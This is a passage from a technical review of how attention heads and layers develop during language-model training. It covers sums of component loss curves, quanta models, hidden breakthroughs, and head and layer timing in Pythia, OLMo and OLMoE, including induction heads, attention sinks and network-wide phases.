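The same theory predicts that heads will sometimes change at the same time. In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, the heads learn two directions together if the directions are equally strong. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) study a layer that has to solve several regression tasks, and prove that each head ends up specialising in one of them. Their example has three heads and three equally strong tasks. During a long warm-up, each head becomes slightly more specialised in one task and the loss falls slowly. All three heads then specialise fully within a short period, and the loss curve shows a single sharp drop even though each head has learned a different task.

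Heads can also change together because several of them learn the same direction. With ordinary softmax attention, the heads Sagitova and colleagues studied each learn a combination of directions, such as positive on one and negative on another, rather than specialising in one. When the model learns a new direction, the heads split into those that respond to it positively and those that respond negatively. The transition then corresponds to a direction in the data, and measuring the heads separately would show many of them changing at once. Heads tended to learn single directions only under a different normalisation, in which each head's attention also depends on the other heads' scores.

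The optimiser also affects the timing. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two ways of training linear attention: gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser. It reports that the heads grow one at a time under gradient flow, whereas simplified Muon removes this ordering. The architecture matters too. In the work on linear regression, Zhang and colleagues found that the ability arrives abruptly or improves progressively depending on how the model represents its key and query weights. Two networks trained on the same text could therefore differ in how close together in time their heads develop.

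These models leave out most of a transformer. Sagitova and colleagues' model has a single attention layer with no residual stream, so no head takes another's output as input. Much of the theory also assumes very small initial weights. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), which makes this assumption, the query and key weights stay close to zero throughout the first stage while other weights grow. That would fit a language model that learns which token follows which before its heads attend to anything in particular, but the match is only suggestive. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the relationship between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and head specialisation is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

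### Adding the curves

The whole-network loss curve is a sum of component curves. Over a very short stretch of training, the change in loss is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. Adding up only the terms for one head's weights gives that head's share of the change.

Under gradient flow, every weight moves down its own slope, so no component can raise the loss, and the loss is flat only if no component is lowering it. A component can still change while the loss is almost flat. In the equation for a, growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about half the time that the head needs to reach its midpoint, yet this growth would barely show in the loss. Real optimisers use small batches and momentum, so one component can also raise the loss for a while as another lowers it.

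The LLC has no such rule. For example, the wrLLC curves of the multigram heads rise and later fall. The LLCs of separate parts don't strictly add up, but if they do so approximately, the total is flat when no component is changing or when the rises and falls cancel out. The total can therefore plateau even while components are still changing.

Suppose one group of heads rises along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at step 4,000, and another falls by the same amount along the same curve with its midpoint at step 6,000. If each transition takes about 2,200 steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent, the total peaks at step 5,000, when the rise is 88 per cent complete and the fall is 12 per cent complete. A researcher would place a stage boundary at step 5,000, although neither group starts, finishes or reaches its midpoint there. If the fall were twice as large, the peak would move to about step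 4,770 without any change in the timing of either group. If both groups had the same midpoint and the same size, the two changes would cancel and the total would stay flat. Similar cancellation may have happened in the runs without LM3.

### How often everything would pause

A genuine pause, when no component is changing, should be much rarer in a network with more components. As an illustration that does not come from any of the papers, assume that each head goes through one transition lasting 5 per cent of the training run, and that the transitions start at random times, independently of one another. At a given moment, each head then has a 95 per cent chance of not changing, so the chance that none of N heads is changing is 0.95 to the power N.

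| Heads | Changing at a given moment, on average | Chance that none is changing | Typical variation in the slope of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, independent | 0.8 | 0.44 | 109 per cent of its average |
| 384, independent | 19 | about 3 in a billion | 22 per cent |
| 384, in 16 groups that change together | 19 | 0.44 | 109 per cent |

The last column assumes that every transition is a rise of the same size and steepness. With 16 heads, the total alternates between pauses and bursts. With 384 heads (24 layers of 16), it climbs almost steadily, without pauses. In the last row, the pauses return because the heads change in groups, as they might if they formed circuits or learned from equally strong signals.

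A single dominant component would also affect the shape of the curve. If one of the 384 transitions were fifty times as large as each of the others, the total would rise about 3.6 times as fast during that transition. This would look like a step, but the curve would still be climbing before and after it. A clear plateau across a large network therefore requires many components to change at the same time, or a few components so large that the others add little to the total.

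That conclusion holds only if the components don't cancel out. If half of the 384 transitions were falls, and all 384 were equally steep, the rises and falls would balance at about 9 per cent of moments. Flat points in the LLC curve would then be common, but their positions would be accidental, so they should move when researchers repeat training with another random seed. Boundaries that stay in place across seeds are better evidence of coordination.

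These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The 5 per cent transition length is a guess, and LM4, the stage in which the induction heads formed, lasted 17 per cent of its training run. If each transition lasted that long, the chance of a complete pause among 16 heads would drop from 0.44 to 0.05. Heads that rise and later fall go through at least two transitions, which also makes pauses rarer. Most importantly, heads in a circuit depend on one another. Independence is a baseline, and clear plateaus in a large model would be evidence against it.

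### Skills that arrive one by one

Before anyone measured the LLC of separate heads, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that smooth improvement is an average over many abrupt steps. The paper sought to explain why the loss of language models falls predictably with more data and larger networks, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. It proposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, roughly in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data.

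They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input is a string of bits, part of which indicates the subtask. The network must decide whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses a different set of three. Subtask frequencies follow a power law, so some subtasks occur far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, at a different time for each one, but the average loss fell smoothly.

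This network was not a transformer and had no attention heads, so the experiment shows only that hundreds of sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues also compared the loss on single tokens across Pythia language models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size. More often it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that most tokens depend on more than one skill. If so, even the loss on a single token can be a sum of several transitions.

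Their theory also suggests when a curve should have visible steps. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, then with the exponent from their experiment the second skill takes 2.6 times as long as the first, but the hundred-and-first takes only 1.4 per cent longer than the hundredth. If each skill also follows the S-shaped curve that starts from a = 0.01, no other skill has reached 10 per cent when the first is half learned, whereas about 80 skills are between 10 and 90 per cent when the hundredth is half learned. Stages would therefore be distinct early in training and overlap later, even if every skill were learned in the same way. This would fit a language model with clear early stages and a long, featureless final one, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

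Later work revised the timing of these transitions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, so the transitions would overlap more from the start. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, predicts that with adaptive optimisers the time needed to reach the nth skill is proportional to n, so skills would arrive at regular intervals. As with Muon, the choice of optimiser affects the relative timing of the transitions.

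*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) suggests that empirical scaling laws may be coarse averages over a hierarchy of tiny transitions, but offers this only as an interpretation.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such transitions in transformers by tracking the loss on each token separately and dividing each token's change in loss among directions in which the weights moved.

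They chose the directions one at a time, each time looking for the one along which the loss curved most steeply and leaving out those already chosen. They then multiplied the slope of a token's loss along each direction by the distance the weights moved along it, and added a correction for curvature. For example, if the slope is −0.3 and the weights move by 0.1, that direction lowers the token's loss by about 0.03. Adding up these contributions over training gives each token one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then grouped tokens with similar curves.

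The researchers' first model, with three layers and 9 million weights, learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew in advance that the task involves two kinds of skill, working out each digit of the answer and carrying a 1 from one column to the next. The table compares four ways of producing the curves. A breakthrough counts as hidden if, on average, it starts after step 1,000, by which point the overall loss had levelled off.

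| Curves used for clustering | Largest share of carrying examples in any cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51 per cent | 0 |
| Change in that loss | 52 per cent | 0 |
| Loss divided among single weights | 79 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
| Loss divided among the chosen directions | 97 per cent | 35.5 per cent |

The loss on each token was enough to separate the digits, which the model learned at clearly different times. Carrying showed up only when the researchers also separated the directions of movement. Tracking the loss on single tokens is therefore not always enough, because predicting one token can depend on several skills.

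The figure of 35.5 per cent shows when the clusters change but not how abruptly. The researchers date a breakthrough by the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. For each direction, they also removed the tokens whose loss rose along it (on average 2,361 of 5,000) and any tokens that the algorithm could not place in a cluster.

They repeated the experiment with a 40-million-weight model that learned from English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the average loss, 22 had at least one cluster that fitted a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, the loss on one cluster fell while the loss on another rose by a smaller amount, so the two changes partly cancelled. One of these clusters contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other contained similar-looking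 phrases with a different role, such as items in a list.

These results support the view that a smooth loss curve hides many separate changes. They don't tie those changes to heads or layers, because the directions come from the curvature of the whole network and can involve many components at once. Dividing the loss among single weights revealed far fewer hidden breakthroughs than dividing it among directions that combine them. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the addition experiment, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect this to be an obstacle for larger models.

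### One head, then two

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, come closer to a test at the level of heads. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial labelling task with three versions, each of which gives the same items different labels. The model sees four labelled examples from one version and has to label a fifth item. That item may not be among the examples, so the model can't rely on copying a label and has to work out which version applies.

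With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three visible steps, each with its own circuit:

- At 30 to 40 per cent accuracy, both layers attended only to the item in question, so the model could do little better than choose among the three possible labels.
- At about 75 per cent, the first layer also attended to the labels in the examples, but without matching them to their items.
- At 100 per cent, the first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer used the combined pairs.

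The middle step helps because the labels alone can rule out wrong answers. Minegishi and colleagues calculate the effect for a simpler case with two versions of the task, where no two items share a label and the examples don't include the item being asked about. The model then has two candidate labels, and if one appears in the examples, the other must be correct. With K kinds of item, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess. Expected accuracy is 79 per cent for K = 8 but only 56 per cent for K = 32, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. Measured accuracies closely matched the formula. In the full task, the middle step disappeared when there were many kinds of item. Whether a stage shows up on a whole-network curve therefore depends partly on how much the new circuit improves the score on that data.

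With two heads per layer, the steps largely vanished and accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head settled on the circuit that ignores the examples, while the other developed towards the full circuit. Around step 30,000, that other head attended to the labels in layer one and to the item in question in layer two, the same pattern behind the 75 per cent step in the one-head model. This change did not show in the accuracy curve. The researchers suggest that circuits in large language models may likewise change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

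Averaging over the three versions of the task also hid differences. When one version was much more common than the others, the model tended to memorise the common version's labels first and went straight to the full circuit for the rarer versions. Yet average accuracy differed little from that of training on equal amounts of each.

The experiment shows that adding a second head can smooth a curve, even though the two heads did not change independently. The experiment was small, so it is limited evidence about language models. Minegishi and colleagues found similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, but they looked only after training, so these patterns can't show whether its circuits formed abruptly.

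### Sharp totals from gradual parts

Gradual changes in components can also add up to a sharp change in the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2024 work by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually came to behave like induction heads. Their contributions were largely additive, and together they produced the network's sharp transition.

In a made-up example, forty heads each add to the model's score for the correct token, and each contribution grows linearly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps. A wrong token has a constant score of 20. The correct token overtakes it at step 500, and its probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent in about 110 steps. The probability curve has an obvious transition even though every head's contribution is a straight line. The loss on this token would fall steadily until about step 500 and then flatten out.

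In this example, the contributions add up in the score but not in the probability, because the probability is a nonlinear function of the score. A researcher therefore has to check that the plotted quantity adds up across components before treating a whole-network curve as a sum of component curves. If it doesn't, even a careful search of the heads may show only gradual change when the transition in the whole network is real.

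## Head and layer timing in larger language models

Larger public models have hundreds of heads, and if these developed independently, a curve for the whole network would almost never plateau. Researchers who follow heads through the training of such models mostly identify when a head develops by where it attends or by ablation, rather than with the refined LLC.

Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Each model has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so by step 1,000 a model has trained on about 2.1 billion tokens.

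### Heads that hand over a job

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of their four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when everything outside the set received misleading input. They then scored how strongly the heads in this circuit showed particular behaviours.

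Name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. That period has only four checkpoints, so heads that formed within 1,000 steps of each other can't be put in order.

Individual heads then gained and lost behaviours. In the model with 160 million weights, head 4:6 (layer 4, position 6) became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5:9 was the main successor head, a type that raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, while head 11:0 showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

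The model also kept the same method for finding the name through these changes. In the final model, induction heads pass information to a second group of heads, which steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of these links at earlier checkpoints. These shares were generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles.

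Because the researchers selected heads afresh at each checkpoint, they could see one head replace another. However, they only tested for the algorithm they had found at the end of training, and only once all its parts were present, so they would have missed a different algorithm at the start of training. Circuit membership was more stable in the larger models, so results from the 160-million-weight model may overstate how often heads swap.

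### Induction heads that become something else

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They scored each head for induction by its attention pattern on a repeated random sequence of 50 tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts with correct examples, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

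The researchers traced the top 2 per cent of heads of each type back through training. Induction heads emerged much earlier than function-vector heads. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

The ranking used the heads' final scores, which limits what this result can show. A head that carried function vectors or acted as an induction head for a while, but ended as neither type, would not be in either group.

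Induction heads and function-vector heads also affect different measures of in-context learning. In models above about 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the measure that Hoogland and colleagues used, more than removing function-vector heads did. Accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt depended mainly on function-vector heads. The point in training at which a model acquires in-context learning can therefore depend on the measure.

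Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested every head at each checkpoint instead of selecting heads from the final model. The study covers eight to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE sends each token through only some of its MLP weights, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights are active at a time. Xu fed the models random tokens containing a pair A B and later a second A, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as much to the correct position as to the other positions on average.

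The induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any overlapped little with the final set, and only 29 to 33 per cent of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the final checkpoint. In OLMo 1B, no head dropped out, and the overlap was low because others joined later. Its final set had only three heads, so the first must have had one. The percentages are therefore based on a handful of heads, although the overlap stayed between 20 and 50 per cent when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

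Xu then removed the heads that had lost the induction pattern. In Pythia 1B, all three had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Removing these heads when they first formed lowered accuracy on the random-token test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training did not lower it. OLMoE's head 6:1 had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the final checkpoint, where the model was right only 4 to 5 per cent of the time.

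Finding the earlier copy is one step towards finding what followed it, so head 6:1 had stayed in the circuit, but its role had changed. A test of attention patterns alone would have wrongly suggested that the head had stopped contributing. Only OLMoE had heads that changed in this way, and each model comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how common this change is.

When a head starts developing also depends on the property measured. Head 4:4 was the strongest induction head in the final Pythia 1B. By 0.5 billion tokens of training, its outputs varied in about 27 effective directions, up from fewer than 3 at the previous checkpoint. Its attention did not pass the induction threshold until 6.3 billion tokens, about 12 times as far into training.

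### Induction heads and attention sinks

Xu's study also compares when induction heads and attention sinks form. The table gives the last checkpoint before each milestone and the first at or after it, in billions of tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | by 20 |
| 10 per cent of all heads are sinks | 1.1–6.3 | 117–264 | 20–41 |
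| 50 per cent of all heads are sinks | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |

Xu concludes that sinks formed 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in the two OLMo models, which trained on the same collection of web text. That figure uses the later end of each range. With the full ranges, sinks could have formed 5 to 26 times later in OLMo 1B, and we know only that they formed at least 5 times later in OLMoE. OLMoE's first public checkpoint already has induction heads, so we can't tell from the released weights when they formed.

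The milestones are not equivalent, since the one for induction heads is three heads and the one for sinks is half of all heads. If the sink milestone is lowered to 10 per cent of heads, sinks trail induction heads by one checkpoint in OLMoE and reach the milestone at the same checkpoint in Pythia 1B. The order is still informative, because all three models had their induction heads well before half of all heads became sinks.

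Induction heads appeared and disappeared during training, but Xu found no head that stopped being a sink after becoming one. In OLMo 1B, the number of sinks rose from 19 to 180 of 256 heads between two neighbouring checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, about half the length of Pythia's whole training run, so the heads could have changed all at once or one after another.

### Counting roles in a 7-billion-weight model

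Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed all 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B while the model completed sentences about 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. They used 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the final model at about step 651,600. At each checkpoint, they traced every predicted token back through the network and kept the heads whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted these heads by how widely they contributed:

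- General heads contributed across whole sentences, and their number rose from 94 to 233.
- Relation-answer heads contributed to the answers for one kind of fact, such as capital cities. They rose from 8 to 78.
- Answer-specific heads contributed to the answers for single facts, and rose from 11 to 99.

The few remaining heads had a fourth role, contributing mainly to the subject and the answer. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11 to 41 per cent of all heads. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model starts with general heads and later adds specialised ones.

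The general heads were the most consistent group, and the answer-specific heads changed the most. Of the answer-specific heads found in the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model, only a fifth were in both. That checkpoint is at step 200,000, which leaves 450,000 steps, about 69 per cent of the run, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid change at the end of training.

The definition of the role also makes high turnover likely. A head counts as answer-specific if it contributes to more than 10 per cent of the tokens in the answer to a single fact and doesn't qualify for a broader role. Answers are usually a few tokens long, so contributing to one token of one answer is usually enough to meet the threshold. Small changes near the threshold could move many heads in and out of this group.

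These counts don't show when any particular head changed. They could rise steadily because heads switch on one at a time, or because contributions grow slowly in all heads and cross the threshold at different times. Some of the rise in the number of answer-related heads may also come from the model learning the facts, since the researchers chose facts that the final model answered correctly. Accuracy reached 80 per cent by step 25,000 for facts about places, but not until step 70,000 for facts about people, such as who directed a film.

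The study's first OLMo-7B checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, by which time 94 heads were already general. In Pythia, the name-mover heads had formed by 8 billion tokens. If OLMo-7B developed at a similar pace, its most general heads formed before that first checkpoint. Researchers could check this using OLMo-7B's earlier checkpoints, since it has one every 500 steps for the first 161,000 steps.

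The 32 MLP blocks seemed more stable than the heads. Most had a general role throughout, but many moved to a relation-answer role around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80 per cent. This shift is easier to date than any change in the head counts. However, the researchers used a much higher threshold for MLP blocks, and each block contains many neurons, so its role could stay the same while the neurons inside it changed.

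### A head that is nearly inactive during a dip

Researchers can date a single head's development more precisely when a change in the model's behaviour gives them a reason to look at that head. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied a temporary failure on the "John and Mary" task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, "John". At step 2,000, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7 per cent of the time, well below chance, but it later recovered to near-perfect accuracy. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout.

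In the final 160-million-weight model, head 8:9 mattered most for getting the right answer. It attends to the second "John" and lowers the probability of that name. The researchers chose this head at the end of training and traced it backwards through training.

| Step | Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the dip) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
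| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Almost all of the change in attention happened within 1,000 steps, but the head's effect on the score kept growing for the rest of training. The released checkpoints can't show whether the change in attention took 50 steps or 900. In the 410-million-weight model, the equivalent head's attention rose from 0.062 at the dip to 0.722 at the next measured checkpoint, then fell to 0.336 by the end, while its effect on the score kept growing. Dating that head by its peak attention would pick a checkpoint at which its effect was still growing.

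Dahiya and Blondin traced only the final model's head, so they could have missed another head that did the same job earlier and then stopped. Two other experiments make this less of a concern. In the first, they selected a separate group of heads at the dip itself, so the study looked for causes at both ends of the period. These heads copied the repeated name forward, and replacing their outputs with an average made the models less likely to choose that name. In the second, they copied the mature suppression head's weights into the model at the dip and changed nothing else. In the smallest model, this raised the score for the correct name minus that for the repeated name from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35 per cent of the gap to the +3.79 reached at the end of training. The same experiment closed 68 per cent of the gap in the 410-million-weight model and about 40 per cent in the largest.

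This is good evidence that the head's own weights had to change for the model to recover. Copying weights is one of the few experiments that can separate a head's effect from causes elsewhere in the network. Other components must account for the rest of the gap.

Copying also developed before suppression in two GPT-2 models trained from scratch. The heads that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500, when copying it was already harmful. The two models used different heads for suppression. Copying and suppression therefore seem to develop in a regular order, although the researchers don't know why copying comes first.

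### Heads that follow a performance curve

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the noun in pairs of sentences, and how much of the variation in human similarity ratings these distances explained. They used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M. The share of variation explained jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by step 2,000 it was close to its final value of 0.15.

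Two heads in layer 3 attended more and more to the adjective before the noun, roughly in step with the score. By the end of training, one of them gave the adjective 76 per cent of its attention, far more than the average head.

The researchers chose these heads because their attention best predicted the performance curve across training, so the agreement in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The score also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the training step, which alone explained 85 per cent of its variation, so any head whose attention grew steadily on a logarithmic axis would also have matched well. Ablating the two heads made the model worse at telling the meanings apart, which is better evidence.

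It is also unclear whether the heads specialise in ambiguous words. The cue was originally always an adjective just before the noun, where a previous-token head would attend anyway, and the heads' behaviour was fragile when the researchers moved the cue or changed its part of speech. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads in Pythia-14M emerge at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed. Rivière and Trott's dates may therefore mainly reflect when a previous-token pattern emerges.

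For Pythia-410M they found several heads with more robust behaviour, in both early and late layers, but used only 20 checkpoints. After step 10,000, the next two were at steps 25,000 and 50,000. Checkpoints this far apart can show that a head's attention has risen, but not the order of most later changes.

### Which layers specialise first

The two-layer model offers little evidence about depth, but larger models have enough layers to test whether some develop earlier than others. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of an attention-based transformer early in training. The formulas predict that every layer starts by learning the same simple statistics, such as which token tends to follow which and which tokens are interchangeable. In checkpoints from early in Pythia-1.4B's training, almost every layer closely matched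 the formulas.

Im and colleagues studied separate heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of the 24-layer model. The heads in layer 13 were the first to differ strongly from one another in how closely they matched the formula, while layer 2 was slowest to learn the shared pattern. The researchers suggest that specialisation begins in intermediate layers.

Three layers are too few to establish an order. Heads might separate even sooner in layer 8 or layer 18, which the head-by-head comparison leaves out. Averaging over all the heads in a layer gave a different order, in which the weights began to drift away from the shared pattern in the earlier layers. The two results are compatible, because the heads in a layer can all move away from that pattern in the same direction without becoming different from one another. Which layer changes first therefore depends on whether we measure a layer's average or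 the spread among its heads.

Attention sinks can be used to compare timing across all layers. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, Xu found the first 14 sink heads at step 3,000, between layers 6 and 14. Layer 4 had none then, but seven of its eight heads had become sinks by step 10,000. Layers 0 to 3 never had any. In OLMoE, sinks had appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13 by the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, but did not appear in layer 2 until about 2,500 billion. Xu describes this as spreading outwards from the middle.

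The pattern is less clear in OLMo 1B. At 117 billion tokens, all 19 of its sinks were in layers 3 to 5, closer to the bottom than to the middle, and by the next checkpoint almost every layer above them had some. Xu dates the first sink in layer 4 to 10 billion tokens, but this is doubtful because Xu counted no sinks at 23 or 52 billion. The firmest result is that layers 0 and 1 had no sinks at any checkpoint in any of the three models.

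### Which layers settle first

A layer can also be dated by when it stops changing. *Layer by Layer* (2025) finds that the earliest layers of the Pythia models change very little after the initial phase of training, while the middle layers change most. Their representations, for example, become increasingly compressed during training.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares checkpoints taken every 10,000 steps with the final model. It describes each layer by a dictionary of vectors built from the layer's activity, and measures how similar each dictionary is to its final version. Only the first two layers settled before training ended, and they did so in the last third of training. At the second-to-last checkpoint, similarity fell with each successive layer. Earlier studies it cites, of image classifiers and Pythia, also found that early layers converge first.

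This order is consistent with the finding that middle layers specialise first, because a layer can start to change early and still finish late. The order is also partly a result of how settling is measured. Any late change in layer 3 can alter the activity of every layer above it through the residual stream, even if the weights in those layers have stopped changing. Measuring the change in each layer's weights would separate a layer's own changes from those passed up from lower layers.

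Comparison with the final model also measures only how far a layer is from its final state, so a layer that took on a useful intermediate form and later lost it would look unfinished. Heads that do one job and then another, such as OLMoE's early induction heads, would look unfinished during their first job.

Massive activations, a few entries in a model's internal vectors that are far larger than the rest, also vary by layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that in the finished LLaMA2-7B they first appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. This is the order in which the network computes them, so it doesn't show which layer acquired them first during training.

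*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, 2025) tracks massive activations across the checkpoints of several Pythia models. The ratio of the largest activations to the median follows a smooth five-parameter curve over training, and the study reports that a model's design largely predicts this curve. A separate curve for each layer could let researchers compare layers directly. A good fit suggests gradual development, but it can't rule out abrupt changes between checkpoints.

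## Evidence for phases shared by the whole network in larger models

Attention heads in the larger public models take on their roles at different times, but a network can still pass through phases as a whole. Researchers have reported such phases in the models' predictions, in the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and in the matrix that turns the last of those vectors into token scores. Most of these results describe the whole network or pool many layers, so they don't show whether the components changed together or only their average changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* deliberately leaves this open, using "phase transition" for any qualitative shift without assuming that behaviour and internal structure change at the same time, or abruptly.

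### Predictions that follow word statistics

The broadest evidence comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which compared 1,418 checkpoints. These came from the full range of Pythia models, GPT-2 models trained on other web text, and 18 smaller models that the researchers trained themselves. Six of the 18 are transformers, six are Mamba models and six are RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV carry information along a text in a running state instead of using a transformer's attention heads.

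At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the log-probability that the model gave to about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this number from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how similar its meaning is to that of the earlier words. All the variables have the same spread, so the coefficients are comparable. Over training, the coefficients changed in the same order in every model:

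- In phase 1, the coefficient for word frequency rose sharply from around zero. The one for similarity also rose, while the one for 5-grams dipped slightly below zero.
- In phase 2, the frequency coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose.
- In phase 3, the changes slowed and the coefficients began to settle.

The pattern was almost the same with other random seeds, with word counts from a different text collection, and with two kinds of word vector. The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. Counting training tokens instead of steps did not explain these differences.

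Because models without attention heads show the same phases, the phases can't depend on a particular sequence of heads forming. From step 80 on, the predictions of the small transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. This is strong evidence for a cause that all the models share, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest factor. But if networks with such different parts behave so similarly, we can't tell from their behaviour which parts changed or whether they changed together.

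The regression's three quantities also explained less of the variation in the models' log-probabilities later in training. The share was 86 to 98 per cent when the frequency coefficient peaked, then fell, to not much more than half in the largest models. The Mamba and RWKV models trained for only 4,000 steps, on about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison between architectures covers only early training.

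### Internal vectors that spread out and contract

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for phases inside the network. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights and two sizes of the open model OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion. For 15,000 pieces of web text, they took the last layer's vector at the final token and measured how many directions these vectors effectively use. If pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies along direction i, the effective number is

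exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

When the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the result is 100. If one direction takes half of it and the other 99 share the rest, the result is about 20.

In both families, this number first fell quickly, then grew to two or three times its low point, and then fell again more slowly. The boundaries between phases are the turning points of this curve. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, the number rose and fell again later in training, so there can be more than three phases. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of texts, the text length and the dataset.

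The phases also lined up with changes in the model's behaviour. In Pythia, the researchers compared the model's predictions on trivia questions with those of a program that looks up the longest matching sequence in the training text. The agreement peaked late in the expansion, while the model's answers improved mostly during the contraction. This fits the order that Michaelov and colleagues found, with short word sequences first and less local patterns later. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

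They also found the three phases in the intermediate layers and concluded that the change is global. But the layers share the residual stream, so one strong direction added by an early layer could lower the number in every later layer. To find out whether the layers changed together, researchers would have to measure what each layer adds to the stream.

The effective number of directions is also a poor guide to how much of the network's computation has changed. In Pythia-1B, removing the ten strongest directions changed accuracy on science questions from 84 to about 85 per cent, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5 per cent. A few strong directions can therefore dominate the curve even when most of the information needed for the task is in the other directions.

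### An early jump in the residual stream

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more abrupt change in Pythia-1.4B, which it follows through 19 checkpoints. It uses "phase" in the physics sense, meaning a state of a system such as liquid or solid, and examines when training moves the network from one state to another.

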